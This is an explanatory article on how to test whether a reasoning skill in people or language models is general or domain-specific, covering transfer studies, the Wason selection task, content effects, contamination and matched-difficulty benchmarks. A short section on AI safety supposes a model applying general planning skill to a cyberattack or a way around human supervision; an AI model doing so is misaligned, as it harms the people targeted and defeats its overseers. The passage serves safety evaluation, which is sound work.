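# Measuring whether a reasoning skill is domain-general or domain-specific

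## What it means for a reasoning skill to be general

A reasoning skill is domain-general if it works on problems from many subjects, and domain-specific if it works only on the kind of problem through which a person or machine learned it. A detective who is good at finding contradictions in alibis may be no better than anyone else at finding them in financial accounts. Psychologists and teachers have argued about such cases for more than a century, because the answer bears on what schools should teach. The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text and are tested on mathematics, law, medicine and many other subjects.

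A skill is a capacity to get a certain kind of task right repeatedly, including on problems that are new to the solver. A domain is a family of problems with a common subject matter, such as mathematics, law or logic puzzles. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a kind of search: the solver moves from the question to the answer through intermediate steps, chooses each step based on the last, and stops when some condition is met, so a harder problem takes more steps. They distinguish this from memorization, which is reproducing a text almost word for word, and from what they call comprehension, which is answering by learned association. In one of their examples, the solver must say where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the options include "populated areas". The link between the two phrases is enough to pick the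 right answer. Other researchers use looser definitions, but this one is useful in practice because it separates reasoning from recall, and a system with a huge stock of remembered answers could look competent in every subject without having any general reasoning skill.

Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of problem caused by training on another. It can be negative, as when an old habit interferes with a new task. Near transfer is to problems that closely resemble the training problems, as when a pupil practices dividing three-digit numbers and gets better at dividing four-digit ones. Far transfer is to problems that share little with them on the surface, as it would be if the same practice made the pupil better at checking an argument in a newspaper. Many problems fall between these extremes, and transfer can also be partial. Training might add 20 points to scores on very similar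 problems, 5 points on less similar ones, and nothing on the least similar. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and we can only say whether a skill is general after specifying the domains and how much of the gain must carry over to them.

### How psychology met the question

For centuries the usual view was the theory of formal discipline, which holds that exercise strengthens mental capacities such as memory and reasoning, whatever the exercise is about. Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016), in *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?*, trace the idea to Plato's *Republic* and observe that colleges still use it to justify compulsory algebra. They also describe an early attempt by the philosopher and psychologist William James to test it on himself. He memorized 158 lines of a poem by Victor Hugo at about 50 seconds a line, spent many days learning *Paradise Lost*, and then memorized another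 158 lines of the Hugo poem at 57 seconds a line. James admitted that he was tired the second time, so he had four students repeat the exercise. Two got faster and two did not.

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published a more careful test. People guessed the areas of various shapes, practiced at length on rectangles, learning the true area after each guess, and then guessed the first set again. They improved less on other shapes than on rectangles like the practiced ones, and some did not improve on the other tasks at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two contain "identical elements". These elements could be simple. For example, someone who had learned what 49 square centimeters looks like as a rectangle could compare a triangle with it, and someone who had noticed a tendency to guess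 low could correct for it on other shapes too.

Thorndike's side won the argument, though less cleanly than textbooks suggest. Simons and colleagues point out that neither theory defines its terms well enough to tell a "capacity" from an "element". Thorndike thought that learning Shakespeare's sonnets should help with learning Bible verses, since both draw on the same elements of memory. James had treated the lack of such a benefit from one poem to another as evidence against a general capacity. The two theories may differ only in how large a unit of learning they assume. There is also evidence that training in reasoning can transfer. Two years of graduate study in psychology or medicine, which demand reasoning about probabilities, improved students' handling of if-then statements more than graduate study in chemistry did. Anyone testing for transfer should say beforehand what the shared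 element is supposed to be, because otherwise almost any result will fit.

Another way to test whether a reasoning skill is general is to keep the logic nearly fixed and change the content. Researchers have done this with a puzzle that the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so nothing on the back of the 4 could break it. According to Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students got this right, and nearly half chose A and 4.

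When the rule is about drinking age and the cards stand for four customers in a bar, most people readily see that they should check the beer drinker's age and what the sixteen-year-old is drinking. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and found that, among choices of the four standard combinations of cards, the correct one made up 19% for abstract rules, 29% for everyday rules (about means of transport, for instance) and 64% for rules about what someone must or may do.

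This is the classic evidence that human reasoning depends on subject matter, but the jump to 64% overstates the effect of content alone. The task changes too, because people look for someone breaking a rule in the drinking problem but have to find out whether the rule is true in the card problem. Moving from abstract to everyday rules is closer to a pure change of content, and it produces a gain of ten points.

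Finding a content effect, even a large one, also doesn't establish its cause. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argued that natural selection gave people specialized procedures for reasoning about exchanges of benefits, where it is useful to notice who has taken a benefit without meeting the condition for it. One rival explanation was that people reason the same way about everything but have more experience with some contents than others. Another was that they learn rules about permission through a general-purpose learning process. All three accounts can explain success on the drinking problem, so Cosmides designed eight further tests for which the accounts made different predictions, and reported that all eight favored the evolutionary account.

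Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written versions of Wason's task to five language models, all now several generations old. Like people, the models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, clearly in three cases and marginally in two. No model has an evolved faculty for social exchange, so the same pattern of successes and failures can have more than one origin. The result does not refute Cosmides's account of human beings, because the models may have picked up the pattern from text that people wrote.

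At the end of the twentieth century, reviewers still disagreed about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), attributed this to researchers using the word "far" for different things. They split the distance between training and test into nine dimensions. Three concern what is transferred: how specific the learned skill is, what sort of change in performance the test measures, and how much the person has to remember and recognize without help. The other six concern the setting, namely the knowledge domain, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social situation, and the modality (written or spoken, for example). A study can be far on one dimension and near on all the rest, so Barnett and Ceci thought it a mistake to look for a single number for the size of far transfer. They found substantial transfer under some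 conditions and no tests under others. Some of the nine dimensions, such as physical place, matter little for a language model. But the knowledge domain, the form of the question, and the presence or absence of a hint about which method to use can all be varied separately, and anyone who claims far transfer ought to state which of them changed.

The largest body of evidence on people comes from brain training, the computer games and exercises that companies sell as a way to improve general mental ability. Simons and colleagues reviewed the published studies that the leading companies cited as support. They found extensive evidence that people improve on the tasks they practice, less evidence that they improve on closely related tasks (near transfer), and little evidence that they improve on distant tasks or in everyday life (far transfer). None of the studies met all of the reviewers' design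 standards. Gobet and Sala later reached a similar conclusion in *Cognitive Training*, a larger synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering memory exercises, video games, music and chess, with almost 22,000 participants. Near transfer remained after they corrected for placebo effects, but far transfer, already negligible, disappeared once they also corrected for publication bias.

*Cognitive processing speed training may have the potential to delay dementia* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment that followed older adults for 20 years. Those who trained their speed of processing and were assigned to later booster sessions had a 25% lower risk of a dementia diagnosis. This is little evidence that they reasoned better on new problems, because a diagnosis is a health outcome. In the same experiment, training in reasoning brought no statistically significant benefit.

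The research on people doesn't establish how general a machine's reasoning skills are, because machines learn differently and from far more material than any person reads. But it does show that improvement on a practiced task proves little about whether the skill is general.

### Language models and their scores

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the model better at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to the ones that an automatic check finds correct. This second method suits mathematics and programming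 because a computer can check a numerical answer or run code. Such a check is harder to build for an essay on ethics, which is one reason people want to know whether reasoning learned from mathematics carries over to other subjects.

The base model is the model before the training whose effect an experimenter wants to measure. Pretraining text touches on nearly every subject, so the base model has usually seen some material from a held-out domain, one that the experimenter keeps out of the later training and uses only for testing. If a month of mathematics training improves a model's legal reasoning, the training may have taught the model something new, or may only have made it use more reliably what it had already learned in pretraining. Both count as transfer, but they support different predictions about a domain that the pretraining text hardly covered.

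Researchers usually measure performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with agreed answers, and report accuracy, the share that the model gets right. Interpreting accuracy requires knowing the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which depends on the form of the test. Wason's task has 16 possible selections, counting all four cards and none, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Wason's first students did worse, with five of 128 (about 4%) answering correctly. Lampinen and colleagues required a selection of exactly two cards, which leaves six possible pairs and raises the chance level to about 17%. The people they tested did not score significantly above that level overall.

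Yet those people tended to choose the two cards mentioned in the rule, which is a consistent but wrong method rather than guessing. The slowest 15% of them did beat chance, though only on the realistic rules. A test-taker can therefore score at chance despite reasoning in a definite way, or score well without doing so. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that evaluators should examine the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. That helps only if the steps a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer, which has to be tested separately.

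### Three claims under one name

When someone says that a model has a general reasoning skill, they may mean that it performs well in many domains (breadth), that training it in one domain improves its performance in another (transfer), or that it uses the same internal process in different domains (a shared mechanism). People often confuse these claims, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

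A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose three models each get extra training on logic puzzles but none on contract law. The contract law test asks for short written answers, so guessing earns almost no points. After the training, an experimenter switches off the parts of each model that draw the inferences in puzzles and gives the contract law test again.

| What the model has | Puzzle score, before and after training | Contract score, before and after training | Contract score with the puzzle parts off |
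|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth only | 90%, then 96% | 88%, then 88% | 88% |
| Transfer only | 20%, then 45% | 15%, then 27% | 27% |
| Shared mechanism only | 85%, then 93% | 20%, then 20% | 2% |

The model with breadth was pretrained on many puzzles and contracts and learned a separate method for each. It is good at both, but more training on puzzles does not improve its performance on contracts, and its answers about contracts do not depend on the parts of the model used for puzzles.

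In the model that shows transfer, training on puzzles taught it to write out more steps before answering. This also helps it with contracts, although it is still poor at both tasks and uses different parts of itself to draw inferences about contracts than about puzzles. As Thorndike and Woodworth would have insisted, a gain can spread from one task to another only if the two have something in common, but what they share need not be the reasoning.

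The last model uses the same process to apply an if-then rule in a puzzle and in a contract. It fails most contract questions because it does not know what the legal terms mean. Puzzle training cannot teach it those terms, so its contract score does not change. But switching off the shared process removes even the few correct answers it gave on contracts.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Scores in many domains are evidence about breadth, and some researchers also infer a general factor of ability from how those scores correlate across models. Testing for transfer requires a training experiment with a comparison. Testing for a shared mechanism requires looking inside the model for its circuits, the small sets of internal parts that cause its answers on a task. Which claim matters depends on the use. A law firm choosing a model needs only evidence of breadth, provided the tests resemble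 the firm's own work. A developer deciding what to train on next needs to know about transfer. Knowledge of the mechanism is most useful for predicting behavior on untested problems.

### Why AI safety researchers ask

Researchers in AI safety, who study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, are often in that last position. Suppose a company trains a model to manage software projects, and the model becomes good at breaking a goal into steps, foreseeing obstacles and revising the plan when something fails. If this skill is specific to software, the model would have to learn separately how to plan a cyberattack or a way around human supervision, and tests of the software skill would reveal little about its ability to do so. If the skill is general, the model may be able to plan in areas where no one meant to train it and perhaps no one has tested it. A harmless planning test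 can therefore stand in for a dangerous one only to the extent that both draw on the same skill.

A system can have a general skill without having general goals, because a skill is something it can do and a goal is something it tends to bring about. A model that can plan a burglary as competently as a holiday may have no tendency to do either unless asked, and a model with a persistent, far-reaching aim may be a poor planner. Proving that planning transfers from software to other fields would therefore not show what the model will use it for. Finding that out requires separate tests of how the model behaves when it has a choice. Those tests would matter more if planning did transfer, because a model with a bad aim can do more damage if it can plan well in any field.

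## Defining the skill and choosing the test domains

"Planning" and "reasoning" are too vague to test. If a model plans software projects well but holidays badly, one observer can conclude that its planning skill is narrow, while another can reply that arranging a holiday isn't really planning. To make a claim of generality testable, researchers have to define the skill as a procedure, list the domains where it should apply, and state in advance which result would count against the claim.

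A useful definition of a reasoning skill excludes some problems, because otherwise any success would count as evidence of the skill. For example, the skill of satisfying several constraints at once can be defined by its procedure. The solver starts with some items and some places to put them, uses each constraint to rule out arrangements, and stops when only one is left. This procedure solves staff schedules, seating plans, exam timetables and many logic puzzles. It does not solve every problem about staff and shifts, since adding up wages takes a different procedure.

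A researcher might then claim that a model can find the one valid arrangement of up to six items under up to five constraints, in rotas, seating plans and timetables, provided that the prompt explains any special terms. If the claim is true, accuracy on seating plans and timetables should be within, say, 10 points of accuracy on equally difficult rotas. A gap of 25 points on seating plans would refute it. If the claim is instead about transfer, training on rotas should raise the seating score by, say, at least half as much as it raises the rota score. These thresholds are a matter of judgment, but the researcher has to choose them before seeing the scores. If timetables turn out to be an exception, "general except for timetables" is a new claim that needs testing on new problems.

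A benchmark's title is a poor guide to the procedure it tests. Nwadike and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions. In one question from its section on logical fallacies, the solver must name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The solver has to remember the answer, "appeal to ignorance", because reasoning about the question would not produce the term. Anyone choosing test domains should therefore read a sample of the problems and write down the steps each one requires.

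### Rival explanations of a good score

A model that practices on rotas and then does well on seating plans may have a general skill, but at least five other things could produce the same score.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked problems: the training data contained the test problems or close copies | Write new problems of the same difficulty | The score falls on the new problems |
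| Familiar format: the model has learned to handle, say, four-option questions | Ask for the same answers in another form | The score falls when the form changes |
| Shared vocabulary: words such as "before" and "next to" trigger a learned response | Retell the problems in words that the training problems did not use | The score falls after the retelling |
| Background knowledge: the model knows more facts about the subject | Put the necessary facts in every prompt | The model's advantage shrinks |
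| Longer answers: the model has learned to write out more steps | Give the comparison model the same instructions and the same room to write | The comparison model catches up |
| General skill | Apply all of these controls | The score survives them |

Longer answers can raise a model's accuracy considerably, which is easy to overlook. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked the open model Qwen2.5-32B to judge whether short arguments were logically valid. It got 81.6% right when it answered at once and 94.6% when it wrote out its reasoning first, a gain of 13 points without any training. Training that taught a model only to write out its steps could therefore look as if it had spread a reasoning skill to new domains. One could reasonably call working step by step a general skill, but it is a different skill from satisfying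 constraints.

A low score can also have causes other than a lack of the reasoning skill. A model may fail a seating-plan problem because it lacks a fact, such as where the head of a table is, or because it gives the right arrangement in a form that the grading program can't read. The same controls help here. If the score rises when the prompt supplies the missing fact, the original failure was at least partly due to missing knowledge.

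### Crossing the logic with the surface

An experimenter can separate several of these explanations by varying a problem's logical structure independently of its surface (its story and vocabulary). For example, a small constraint puzzle can be told as a staff rota. Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan each work one day from Monday to Thursday. Dan works on Tuesday, Ana works earlier in the week than Ben, and Ben and Cara do not work on consecutive days. Ben and Cara can't fill both Wednesday and Thursday, so Ana must work one of those days. Since she works before Ben, she has Wednesday and he has Thursday, which leaves Monday for Cara.

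The same puzzle works as a seating plan. Four guests sit in a row, Omar has the second chair from the left, Lena is somewhere to the left of Max, and Max and Ines are not side by side. It also works with abstract symbols, where p, q, r and s are placed in a row so that s is second, p comes before q, and q and r are not adjacent. The solution steps are identical in all three versions, and the symbols end up in the order r, s, p, q.

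The experimenter can change the logic but keep the surface by writing a different problem about the nurses. Suppose they start in alphabetical order, with Ana on Monday and Dan on Thursday. Ana swaps days with Cara, and then Cara swaps with Dan. The solver can find that Dan now works on Monday by updating a list after each swap, without ruling out any arrangements. A problem about swapping symbols in a row changes both the logic and the surface.

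Suppose five models train on constraint-type rota puzzles. The table gives invented figures for the change in each model's accuracy on new problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Constraints, rota | Constraints, seating | Constraints, symbols | Swaps, rota | Swaps, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | +27 | +25 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +30 | +4 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| C | +30 | +5 | +1 | +24 | +2 |
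| D | +30 | +28 | +26 | +27 | +25 |
| E | +30 | +26 | +3 | +2 | +1 |

Model A improved on puzzles with the same logic as the training puzzles, whatever their story, and hardly at all on others, as we would expect if it had learned a general skill of satisfying constraints. Model B improved only on new rota puzzles, so it probably learned something that depends on both the story and the logic, such as a shortcut that happens to work for the way the training rotas were written. Model C improved on anything involving rotas, which suggests that it became more familiar with the language of shifts and weekdays.

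Model D's results are the easiest to misread. All five of its scores rose, which could reflect a broader skill than the one under test, longer answers, or a better grasp of the answer format. This design cannot distinguish between those possibilities, so the experimenter would have to go back to the controls for length and format.

Model E applied what it learned to people in chairs but not to letters. It may rely on everyday knowledge about people and places, or it may have misunderstood the notation. Asking it which letters touch s in the row r, s, p, q would help to distinguish these explanations. If it answers incorrectly, its failure on the symbol puzzles is weak evidence about its skill with constraints.

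Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran an experiment of this kind using puzzles about what people can work out from one another's knowledge. In a classic version, a father tells a group of children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. Each child sees every forehead except their own, and the father asks repeatedly who knows whether their own is muddy. A child who sees only clean foreheads knows at once that her own is muddy, and the others can draw conclusions from who knew the answer in each round.

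Gabay and colleagues changed the surface by using new stories, such as one about gymnasts who know which of the others have reached a final. They changed the logic by letting each person see only a random selection of the others. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to puzzles with a yes answer and puzzles with a no answer.

| Model | Classic story, full view | New story, full view | Classic story, partial view | New story, partial view |
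|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

When everyone could see everyone else, changing the story hardly affected performance, so these models did not depend on having seen the version about muddy children. Performance fell steeply when people could see only some of the others. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognize a familiar pattern and apply its known solution, with limited ability to work out who knows what from first principles.

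The fall is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because partial views also make the puzzles harder. A short formula gives the answer with full views, but with partial views the solver has to track many possible situations. Gabay and colleagues acknowledge the added difficulty but attribute part of the fall to unfamiliarity, and their design can't show how large each part is. GPT-5's two scores with partial views are more informative because the logic is the same in both. It did worse with the classic stories (0.34) than with the new ones (0.56), perhaps because the classic stories prompt it to give their well-known solutions, which no longer fit.

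Gabay and colleagues left five of the nine models out of their main comparison. These models scored between 46% and 52% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, where guessing yes or no would earn 50%. The prompt told models to give the answer before explaining it. A model without a separate thinking stage could not have worked through the puzzle before answering, so these failures may reflect the answer format more than the skill.

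### Content effects in language models

Changing a problem's surface content can also bring in beliefs about the world. Lampinen and colleagues found that language models did better on Wason's card selection task when the rules were realistic. Researchers call this a content effect. A model with a large content effect will appear to reason better in some domains than in others, even if the logic is the same.

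Bertolazzi and colleagues tested deductive reasoning with 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises or conclusion are false. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" is invalid but has a believable one. A solver who ignored the content would do equally well on believable and unbelievable conclusions.

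Their measure takes the difference in accuracy that believability makes for valid arguments, takes the corresponding difference for invalid ones, and averages the two:

content effect = ½ × [(valid and believable − valid and unbelievable) + (invalid and unbelievable − invalid and believable)]

When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, its accuracy on these four groups was 100%, 60.9%, 98.0% and 67.5%, in the order of the formula. The differences are 39.1 and 30.5 points, which average to a content effect of 0.348, where 0 means no effect and 1 means believability determines every answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the effect fell to 0.096. For a newer model, Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014. Requiring immediate answers can therefore make a skill look tied to its subject when the same model would apply it almost evenly if it wrote out its reasoning first. Researchers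 should report results both with and without written reasoning.

SemEval-2026 Task 11, a contest for language researchers, built the content effect into its scoring. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organizers supplied 960 syllogisms, balanced by validity and believability, and divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so a system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy. An accurate but biased system can tie with a less accurate, unbiased one on this combined score, so it is better to publish accuracy and content effect separately as well.

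Another approach is to remove the content. *LogicSkills* (2026) pairs ordinary English sentences with sentences of the same logical form in nonsense words, in the manner of Lewis Carroll. Nonsense words keep beliefs about real things from affecting the answer, but neither they nor abstract notation guarantees that a problem is unfamiliar. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes models that were given only logical formulas and recognized the known problem they encoded. This might be the pigeonhole problem, for example, which asks for a way to give each pigeon its own hole when there are more pigeons than holes. A model that recognizes the problem can use what it already knows about it. The paper argues, reasonably, that recognizing the problem is itself difficult reasoning. But it isn't the step-by-step deduction that the formulas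 appear to require, so a good score on symbolic problems could come from either skill.

### Where held-out problems come from

The surest way to get problems that a model has not seen is to make them after its training has ended. A program can generate them in unlimited numbers, as in Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues' *Reasoning Gym* (2025), which has separate settings for difficulty, structure and style. Generated problems are easy to match and grade, but they tend to look alike. A developer can also train a model on the same program's output, which would make the type of problem familiar to the model even if the exact problems were new.

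Problems that people wrote after the model's training data ended, such as this year's examination papers, are more varied, but their difficulty is harder to control because one year's paper may be easier than the last. They also stop being new once a later model has trained on them, and some may be old problems with small changes.

A private test set is not published. GSM1K, for example, imitated the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and its makers did not release it. With a private set, outsiders have to trust the makers' account of the difficulty and grading. The set also stops being private if anyone who runs it on a company's servers lets the company keep the questions.

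Two other methods modify familiar tasks. Both strongly influenced the debate about whether language models reason, and later work has shown that their results need careful interpretation.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. They asked models to add in base 9 instead of base 10, to write programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 27 + 15 is 43. The procedure is otherwise the same as in base 10, so a model that has learned it in general form should add correctly in both bases.

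A model could fail simply because it had not understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question about each rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. They also picked number bases close enough to ten to keep the difficulty similar. The models of the time did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but much worse than on the ordinary ones. GPT-4's accuracy on addition fell from over 95% in base 10 to under 20% in base 9, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some abstract skill but also relied heavily on habits that fit the usual rules.

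GPT-4 is several generations old, but the pattern reappeared in smaller models after reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 74.8% on a balanced set of problems and 41.2% on problems with rules contrary to fact. A model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper attributes the failures to models reciting what they had memorized instead of applying the new premise, and gives an example from their written reasoning. Accuracy stayed well above zero, which suggests that the models did not rely on recitation alone. The drop measures reliance on habit only if the altered problems were no harder than the others.

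Rewriting a problem is a smaller change than switching domains. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 new sets of 100 problems. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was on the high side of the range of scores on the new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a possible sign that the original problems had leaked into the models' training data. They also suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

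Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. They pointed out that a template that is hard for a model tends to be hard in every version, so 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. After they accounted for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Correcting for number size removed the significance in four of those eight models. One of these small models, phi-2, lost the effect when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble with the arithmetic rather than with deciding which calculations to do.

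A statistically insignificant change doesn't prove that nothing changed, and 100 templates may be too few to detect a small drop. Długosz and colleagues also tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their result doesn't show that every model was reasoning well. Still, it removes much of the support for the sweeping conclusion of 2024.

Researchers can use a language model to rewrite problems into entirely new settings. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a strong model changes the setting and language of a puzzle but keeps its logic and answer. The researchers check that the answer is still the same, and the model then tries to solve its own rewrite. If it fails, it writes another. Finally, the researchers check the logic themselves. They found that 75% of the rewrites needed little or no correction. Because this procedure discards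 every rewrite the model can't solve, the model's scores on the remaining puzzles will overstate its ability. A fair test of that model needs puzzles from another source.

### Matching difficulty and supplying knowledge

A fall in score between two domains is evidence of a narrow skill only if the problems are otherwise equally hard, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic illustrate. For constraint puzzles, an experimenter can keep the number of items, constraints and deductions the same. For arithmetic, Długosz and colleagues measured the load of a problem by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so that 12 and 340 give 1.08 + 2.53 = 3.61. *LPDS* (2026) uses the GSM-Symbolic templates to vary the difficulty while preserving the logic, which shows how far a score can move without a change of domain.

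Counting steps does not capture everything that makes a problem hard, so it helps to try the problems on people or on a different model. Matching difficulty using the tested model's own scores is risky. If an experimenter selects seating plans until the model scores the same on them as on rotas, the only possible result of a test of breadth is that the model is equally good at both. Matching on the base model's scores makes more sense in a training experiment, which measures how much each score changes. The experimenter should then measure the starting scores again on a fresh run, since some of the selected problems will have looked easy or hard by luck.

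The starting score should leave room to rise or fall. A model that gets 90% right before training can gain at most 10 points, and one that gets nothing right may improve a lot and still score zero. Reasoning Gym reports both problems in the same small model, which started at 89.7% on arithmetic and 0.0% on games. A starting score between about 30% and 70% is a sensible target, and on a four-option test it should be well above the 25% expected from guessing.

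Background knowledge is harder to equalize than the number of steps. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tried to isolate it in *IsoSci* with 144 pairs of science problems. The problems in each pair come from different sciences and have the same solution procedure but require entirely different facts. In one pair, the solver finds the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity in one problem, and the acidity of a solution from its concentration and a constant in the other. Both problems require recalling a formula, substituting the values and calculating.

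In this example, whether the two problems share a structure also depends on how finely their steps are described. The gas formula needs only multiplication and division, while the acidity formula needs a square root and a logarithm, so the structures match only if "calculate" counts as one step. Three AI judges rated each pair on criteria that included equal difficulty, and two human experts checked a sample of 50 candidates. Yet the model GPT-4o-mini got 69% of the physics problems right and 54% of the earth science ones. The gap could mean that the model lacked earth science knowledge or that the earth science problems were harder.

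Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to study what models gain from a reasoning mode, in which they work at length before answering. In 69 cases, this mode corrected at least one wrong answer in a pair, and in 63 of those it corrected only one. They concluded that 91.3% of the gains depended on knowledge, because better reasoning should have helped with both problems.

That inference is weak. For Qwen3-32B, the reasoning mode corrected 21 wrong answers but made 20 right ones wrong, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it corrected 8 and made 9 wrong. These look like random changes, which seldom affect both members of a pair. If Qwen3-32B's 21 corrections had been spread at random over the 288 problems, about 96% of the affected pairs would have improved on only one member. The actual figure was 89.5%. The prompt also told models to think step by step in both modes, and 23% of all the calls in the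 study returned no valid answer. The paired design is still good, but it can show where a gain came from only if there is a real overall gain.

A more direct control is to supply the knowledge by running each problem with and without the relevant formula or legal definition in the prompt. If accuracy jumps when the prompt includes it, the model could carry out the procedure but lacked the fact. But a single formula also hints at which method to use, and recognizing the right method may be part of the skill. To avoid this, the prompt can include several formulas from the same subject, only one of which applies, so the model has the facts but still has to choose among them.

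### Measuring how far apart two domains are

Subject names give only a rough idea of how far apart two domains are. If the task is to scale up a recipe, chemistry may be closer to cookery than to the history of chemistry. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this distance by comparing the kinds of steps that problems require.

They took 1,470 problems from benchmarks in mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the problems, and GPT-4o gave every step of the written solutions one of eight labels. The labels were restating the question, setting up, planning, carrying out an operation, branching between cases, checking, giving the final answer, and other. Hu and colleagues then calculated what share of the steps in each domain had each label,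 and compared the shares with a measure called the Jeffreys divergence:

J(P, Q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of label i in the two domains. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose operations make up half the steps in both domains, planning makes up 30% in the first and 10% in the second, and setting up makes up 20% in the first and 40% in the second. Operations add nothing, planning adds 0.2 × ln 3 = 0.22, and setting up adds 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.14, so the divergence is 0.36.

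Hu and colleagues found a divergence of 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks. They take this as evidence that mathematics and code share a style of reasoning that knowledge tasks lack. The divergences clearly support this for code, but less clearly for mathematics. Mathematics is less than half as far from knowledge tasks as code is, and only somewhat farther from knowledge tasks than from code, so it is better seen as lying between the two.

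They also compared benchmarks within each domain and found an average divergence of 0.15 in mathematics, 0.14 in code and 0.19 among the knowledge tasks. Two knowledge benchmarks therefore differ about as much as mathematics as a whole differs from code, although the comparison is rough because pooling a domain evens out the differences inside it. Before claiming that a skill extends to "knowledge tasks", a researcher should test law, medicine and finance separately.

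The measure doesn't reflect the order of the steps, and its label for carrying out an operation covers both multiplying two numbers and applying a clause of a contract. It also depends on how one model wrote the solutions and how another labeled them. Hu and colleagues found that transfer between mathematics and code was stronger in one direction than the other, but the measure can't explain this because the divergence is the same in both directions.

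A single measure of the distance between domains is not enough for the rota problems. A constraint puzzle and a shift-swap puzzle would share most of their vocabulary, and both might consist of setup, a series of operations and an answer. The divergence between their step labels could therefore be close to zero even though they need different procedures. A researcher can deal with this by recording word overlap, step-label divergence and the procedure separately for each test domain, then ranking the domains from near to far before running the test.

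## Checking whether the test problems were in the training data

A domain that looks far from the training problems can still be a poor test of transfer, because the model's earlier training may have included the test problems or equivalent ones. Researchers call this contamination. It can take several forms, and each can be mistaken for a general skill in a different way.

An exact duplicate is a test problem that appears word for word in the training data, apart from formatting. If a model's pretraining text included the seating plans from a published test, along with the answers, the model can score well on them by recall. An experimenter who kept seating plans out of the later training might mistake the high score in this held-out domain for evidence that the skill is domain-general. Training on rotas could also make the model better at retrieving what it has memorized, which would raise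 its seating score even if no reasoning skill had transferred.

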